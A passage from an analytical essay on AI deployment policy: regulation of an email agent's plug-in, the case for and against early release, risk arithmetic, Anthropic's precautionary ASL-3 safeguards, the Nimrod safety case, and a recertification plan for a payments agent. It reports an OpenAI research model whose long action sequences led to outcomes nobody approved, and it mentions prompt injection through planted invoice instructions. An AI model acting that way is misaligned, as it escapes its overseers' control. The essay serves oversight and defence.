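| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies | Voluntary, but partly enforceable in California | Mainly large gains in capability | The company's management | Only if the company adds it as a major feature |
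| OpenAI's training guidelines | Early company guidelines | Findings that could undermine the safety case for a training run | Nobody, if a senior reviewer objects | No |

The American laws and the company policies apply to the model's developer, which may never learn that the firm has installed the plug-in. They also concern disasters, which are far more serious than a leaked salary. OpenAI's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

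The EU Act could cover the plug-in if the agent did high-risk work. If the firm built a recruiting tool on the agent to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to assess it. Adding a plug-in later might then be a substantial modification. But many firms give all their staff a general assistant, which someone in the personnel department then starts using to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the system high-risk. Such an assistant also has no initial assessment, so there is no approved version to compare with the one that has the plug-in.

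Even a firm that accepted these duties might get little help from its suppliers. The European Union requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its tool suppliers about the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers who publish free, open-source tools, including many plug-ins, are exempt. The company behind the original AI system can also avoid having to help by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

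Two European laws that are not mainly about AI come closer to covering the plug-in. The Cyber Resilience Act will impose security duties on makers of commercial software from December 2027. Schnurr notes that, under the Commission's draft guidance, an update can count as a substantial modification if it makes new kinds of attack possible. But the maker would assess the plug-in by itself, and the danger here comes from combining it with a mailbox.

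The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does apply to the combination. If a firm's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, the firm must assess the effects beforehand and review the assessment when the risk changes. If the email agent needed such an assessment, connecting it to the web would be a good reason to review it. The review would cover the salaries and medical notes in the mailbox, but not the firm's merger plans unless they contained personal data.

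## When is early deployment justified, and how should the system be recertified afterwards?

Early deployment is justified when waiting would probably do more harm than the release, counting harm to people outside the company, and when somebody can stop the system before a fault becomes a disaster. Few routine updates meet that test. Afterwards, the developer should reassess the system as if nobody had yet shown it to be safe, because months of use without an accident make people overconfident.

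### The case for acting early

Delaying a protective tool can harm the people it would protect. If scammers are robbing a bank's customers and a new classifier would block the scam, some customers lose money every week that the bank spends on testing. These victims are easy to overlook because nobody investigates whether a faster release would have prevented a fraud. People who defend computer networks have the same problem, since intruders keep attacking while a new tool is being assessed. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but a weaker one for a public release, which gives attackers the tool too.

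Early use also reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases a general policy, called iterative deployment, on this point. The company once expected AI as capable as people to arrive in a sudden leap, so it practised by treating weak systems with great caution, which is why it initially held back its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It argues that iterative deployment also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI may still restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release something the model has produced instead of the model itself. It also warns that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones.

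The best evidence for the policy comes from a research model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use and later brought back. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model could work alone for very long periods, but the existing tests suited shorter tasks. Staff found that each of its actions could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long jobs, and trained this one to do better. A new monitor examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be minor.

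A limited group of employees found these faults, so the episode supports a small, closely watched first stage much more than an early public release. Even that stage had an effect OpenAI could not reverse, because other people saw the results the model had posted online before OpenAI removed them, and used them in their own work. This caused no harm, but a confidential document would have spread just as fast.

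The value of early use also depends on how much of what a company learns carries over to later AI models. A firm that spends months discovering the quirks of one AI model may have to start again with the next. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of companies adopting AI, separates learning in full production from learning in pilots. Even a small pilot can be valuable if it produces a set of tests that the company can reuse.

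*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how safety knowledge goes out of date as AI improves. After a gain in capability of Δ*F*, the share of the knowledge that is still useful is

e^(−*d*Δ*F*)

where *d* measures how quickly it loses value. If *d* is ln 2, half survives each unit of gain. Developers might then do better to learn later, especially if stronger models make safety research more productive, but they face the earlier hazards unprotected. If knowledge keeps its value and research stays equally productive, learning first is best. Both papers are theoretical, so they help to show what the answer depends on and can't say how much any particular release would teach.

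### The case for waiting

People harmed by an early release often had no part in the decision. Hugging Face, for example, was not testing OpenAI's models when those models broke into its servers. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* says that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in how it develops, which is hard to reconcile with releasing a system before those people know about it. Companies' incentives are also poor. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, finds that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually, and that companies won't adopt it at the best rate if they don't bear all the damage they cause.

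Urgency is easy to claim, and the person who claims it often gains from the release. CrowdStrike sent out its faulty update through its fast route, although the update does not seem to have been especially urgent. Temporary permission also tends to last. Some drugs with accelerated approval stayed on sale for years while their makers finished the trials, and an office that has reorganised its work around an AI tool will be reluctant to give it up.

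Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thinks the company's document subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and Brundage worries that OpenAI has moved it to the critics.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is closer to OpenAI's position. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. When critics demanded that OpenAI publish all of GPT-2, nobody knew that the model would turn out to be harmless and that OpenAI's caution would look silly to many people. OpenAI could never have taken the model back once it was published, so Mowshowitz accepts a much faster pace for models that stay on the developer's own servers.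 He also worries that a company that releases each model the moment it is ready encourages others to do the same.

Supporters of early release can fairly reply to the point about consent that the bank's customers didn't choose the delay either. Releasing early and waiting can both harm bystanders, so somebody has to compare the harms. The benefit of early release should be measured against the system already in use. If the bank's old classifier stops nine scams in ten, releasing the new one early can prevent at most the remaining tenth.

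The other two objections are practical, and rules can partly answer them. Someone who doesn't profit from the release can check that the need is real, and an expiry date can end the permission. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use what it learns to release the system or withdraw it. They argue that taxing the harm would not be enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they really expect. Their proposal works only if withdrawal is a real possibility at the second step.

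### A $700,000 delay against a 2% risk

Suppose a developer can release a system now or spend two more weeks testing it. The delay would cost $700,000 in lost benefits. Releasing now carries a 2% chance of a fault that causes a $100 million loss, so the expected loss is $2 million. If the tests would find and remove the fault, waiting is better by $1.3 million. Waiting would break even if the tests removed only 35% of the risk, because 35% of $2 million is $700,000.

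The tempting compromise is to release the system to 5% of users for those two weeks. If *B* is the benefit of releasing to everyone, *p* the chance of the fault, *L* the loss and *f* the share of users, the expected value is

*f* × (*B* − *pL*)

as long as benefit and loss both grow in proportion to the number of users. A smaller *f* makes a bad bet smaller but can't make it a good one. The first two rows below show this, and the other two show what happens when the loss is not simply proportional:

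| Release | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $700,000 | $2,000,000 | −$1,300,000 |
| 5% of users | $35,000 | $100,000 | −$65,000 |
| 5% of users, halted after two of the 14 days if the fault appears | About $34,400 | About $14,300 | About +$20,100 |
| 5% of users, but one malicious user can cause the whole loss | $35,000 | $2,000,000 | −$1,965,000 |

The third row assumes that damage builds up evenly, so halting after two days prevents six-sevenths of it. A full release would also be worthwhile if it could be halted as quickly. The cap therefore helps justify early release only if it makes the halt faster or more certain, for example by letting staff check every action of a small group.

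A small release can also save more than it costs by revealing a fault that the tests would miss. Suppose the developer runs the tests during the same two weeks. The 5% release has an expected cost of $65,000, while releasing the faulty system to everyone has an expected cost of $2 million. The small release therefore covers its cost if it raises the chance of catching the fault by just over three percentage points. This low threshold is probably the best argument for staged deployment, but the argument fails if a small group would never trigger the fault.

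The cap's third advantage is a smaller worst case. A company may survive a $5 million loss and be able to compensate the victims, whereas a $100 million loss would bankrupt it. This advantage disappears in the fourth row, where one attacker with one account might steal a database or break into another company, however many honest users there are. The cap then removes 95% of the benefit without reducing the risk, unless the developer also chooses the users carefully.

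Whether early release is justified can also depend on who bears the loss. If outsiders would bear $90 million of the $100 million, the developer's expected loss is only $200,000. The developer can then expect a net gain of $500,000 from early release, although everyone together can expect a net loss of $1.3 million.

### How far to trust the 2%

Early release breaks even when the chance of the fault is 0.7%. At 0.5%, releasing now is better by $200,000, and at 5%, waiting is better by $4.3 million. Developers have very little evidence about whether the true figure is above or below 0.7%. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence from experience alone, a developer would need about 430 comparable releases without a disaster, and nobody has released that many similar AI systems. The 2% is a judgement, and a manager keen to release can change the answer from waiting to releasing by writing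 0.5% instead.

Uncertainty about the figure does not by itself justify releasing or waiting. Suppose the developer thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3.8%. The average is still 2%, so waiting is still the better choice. If a quick test showed that the chance was 0.2%, however, the developer could release now and gain $500,000 on average; otherwise it would wait. Since the two figures are equally likely, a test that showed which is right would be worth up to $250,000, and would be much more useful than further debate about whether the average is 2% or 1.8%.

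It would help if two people, including one who gains nothing from the release, wrote down their estimates separately. If one writes 0.3% and the other 3%, the calculation does not settle whether to release early.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When a developer can't finish an assessment in time, it can assume the result will be bad and apply the safeguards that result would require. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy requires stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that these safeguards also apply to any model the company has not yet shown to be far enough below that threshold.

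Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that assessments take longer as models approach the threshold for requiring these protections, and that the company was still assessing Claude Opus 4 when it launched the model. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need them. Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic said it activated the safeguards early because it wanted them ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice in refining them.

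The safeguards included safety classifiers, a bug bounty for jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, since the weights are very large files. The safeguards used some extra computing power and blocked some requests from legitimate users. Anthropic could relax them later if the model turned out not to need them.

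A major advantage of this approach over ordinary temporary permission is that late evidence leaves users with unnecessary restrictions instead of unnecessary danger. But it works only if the stricter safeguards would be good enough in the worst plausible case, so Anthropic had to rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, before the launch. The approach also covered only particular risks, and the company's argument about sabotage took another six months.

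*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of changing its earlier promises. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept them, because it called the safeguards provisional and had not declared that the model had crossed the threshold.

### What 30 years of flying hid

A system that has been in use for a while is hard to assess fairly, as the Nimrod aircraft shows. A fire on one over Afghanistan in 2006 killed all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people who worked on it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30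 years, so they thought they were documenting something they already knew.

The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists what they got wrong:

| Statement in the safety case | Actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the area where the fire later started | The area had no such system |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
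| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

Anyone who flew or repaired the aircraft could probably have corrected the second and fourth statements. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrod's base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. When the manufacturer handed it over at a PowerPoint session, 40% of the hazards were still open, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft.

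The Nimrod's thirty years without this accident were evidence that it was safe, but much weaker evidence than they seemed. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that on the day before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, its record alone would have made it look safe. The Nimrod's circumstances had also changed. The aircraft were older and busier than before, and the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes severe pressure on the defence budget from 1998 to 2006.

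Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "Risk Cases", so that the writers would set out to manage risks instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence and others considered risk cases and rejected them. The problem of writers assuming safety remains, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases against some other criticisms, accept that confirmation bias is a credible one.

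### How exceptions become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger disaster and coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept an unsafe practice. Engineers knew that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. *Out of this world*, a paper on what surgeons can learn from NASA, explains that the engineers accepted the damage because earlier flights had come to no immediate harm.

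Researchers have since found the same pattern in ordinary work. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a study based on hospital interviews, describes a clinician who was surprised by a hospital's loose procedure for requesting blood but after a while accepted it as the way things worked there. Staff were often unsure whether to raise a concern about something everyone around them treated as normal.

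*A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane* operations describes pilots whose employers told them to take off and see how bad the weather was. When nothing went wrong, the group came to expect this. One pilot reasoned that if the chief pilot could do it, so could he. *Adverse Moral Selection* points to pressure to perform as the cause, and rarely to malice.

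Most of this research consists of interviews and retrospective studies of accidents. It shows convincingly how exceptions become normal, but not how often they end in disaster. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* observes that investigators seem to find early warning signs after every major accident. They would presumably also find such signs in many organisations that never had a major accident.

A run of early releases without a disaster is weak evidence that the practice is safe. If each release carries a 2% chance of disaster, a developer has an 82% chance of getting through ten without one. Its staff may then think the critics were wrong, even though every release was a bad bet. Over 20 releases, the chance of at least one disaster is 33%. A company should therefore count its exceptions and review them together, since each one looks reasonable by itself.

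### A recertification procedure for the payments tool

The firm with the office email agent wants to use its payments tool before it has the evidence. There is no emergency, because staff can go on paying invoices themselves, so the firm has no good reason to let the agent pay $500 invoices alone on the first day. Letting it prepare payments for staff to approve is easier to justify. The risk is small, and real invoices will provide evidence that the firm would struggle to invent. It could proceed as follows:

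| Step | What the firm does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record what is unproven | Lists the missing evidence, including how often the agent gets a payment wrong and whether planted instructions in an invoice can mislead it | Some evidence, from accidents such as the Nimrod's |
| Name an owner | Makes the head of accounts responsible for accepting the risk and stopping the tool | Judgement, based on aviation practice |
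| Set limits | Has staff approve every payment, and has the bank refuse unknown payees and large sums | Good evidence for the bank's limits, which the firm can test directly |
| Set an expiry date | Ends the tool's access on 31 March unless someone renews it | Judgement |
| Set withdrawal triggers | Writes down in advance which events will stop the tool | Judgement |
| Appoint an independent reviewer | Asks someone outside accounts and engineering to look for reasons to refuse | Some evidence that reviewers find gaps, but little that they prevent accidents |
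| Retest the final configuration | Freezes the agent and repeats every test | Good evidence that small changes can have unexpected effects |

Even the steps backed by good evidence have not been tested together as a procedure for AI agents. Habli and colleagues point out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth their cost.

The record of what is unproven should be short enough for the head of accounts to read, and the clerks who handle invoices should help write it. They may know, for example, that one supplier regularly sends the same invoice twice. Each entry should list the evidence needed to close it, because otherwise an open question can stay in the file until everyone stops noticing it.

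The expiry date should depend on how long it takes to collect the evidence. If the firm handles 300 invoices a week and starts in early January, it will have the 3,000 it needs by mid-March, which leaves two weeks for the review. The next stage, in which the agent pays invoices of up to $100 on its own, needs a separate date. If only a third of the invoices are that small, collecting another 3,000 will take 30 weeks.

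The firm should stop the tool at once if it pays someone who is not on the approved list, because that would mean the bank's controls had failed, or if the model is changed without notice. For ordinary mistakes, the firm could stop the tool if staff have to correct three of the first 500 payments. An agent that met the limit of one wrong payment in 1,000 would need that many corrections only about 1.4% of the time, so there would be few false alarms. The firm should also stop the tool if clerks approve a duplicate invoice that the reviewer has planted, since the approval step is then not working as a safeguard.

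An independent reviewer needs enough access to find problems. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, signed on 16 November 2026, show how hard this is to arrange. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and none is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo Research, one of the four, can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. The firm can give its own reviewer better access at little cost. The reviewer should be able to read every payment record, talk to any clerk in private and report directly to the directors.

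The final retest matters because the agent will probably have changed during the trial. Suppose the firm rewrote the instructions after 1,200 invoices and updated the model after another 1,000. Even if the agent handled all 3,000 invoices without a mistake, only the last 800 are direct evidence about the version the firm wants to keep. With no mistakes in 800 invoices, the true error rate could still be nearly four in 1,000.

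By then, though, the firm has 3,000 real invoices with known correct answers. It can freeze the configuration and run them all again overnight, with the tool disconnected from the bank. It should add invoices the engineers have never seen, because the engineers may have adjusted the instructions to suit the old ones. It must also repeat the tests for leaked emails and planted instructions. Change impact analysis can help decide which tests to run first, but at this point the firm should run them all, since a series of small "no impact" decisions may have hidden a mistake.

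The reviewer then reads the results, initially assuming that the tool is unsafe. The head of accounts decides whether to approve the tool, withdraw it, or renew its temporary permission once, with a stated reason.
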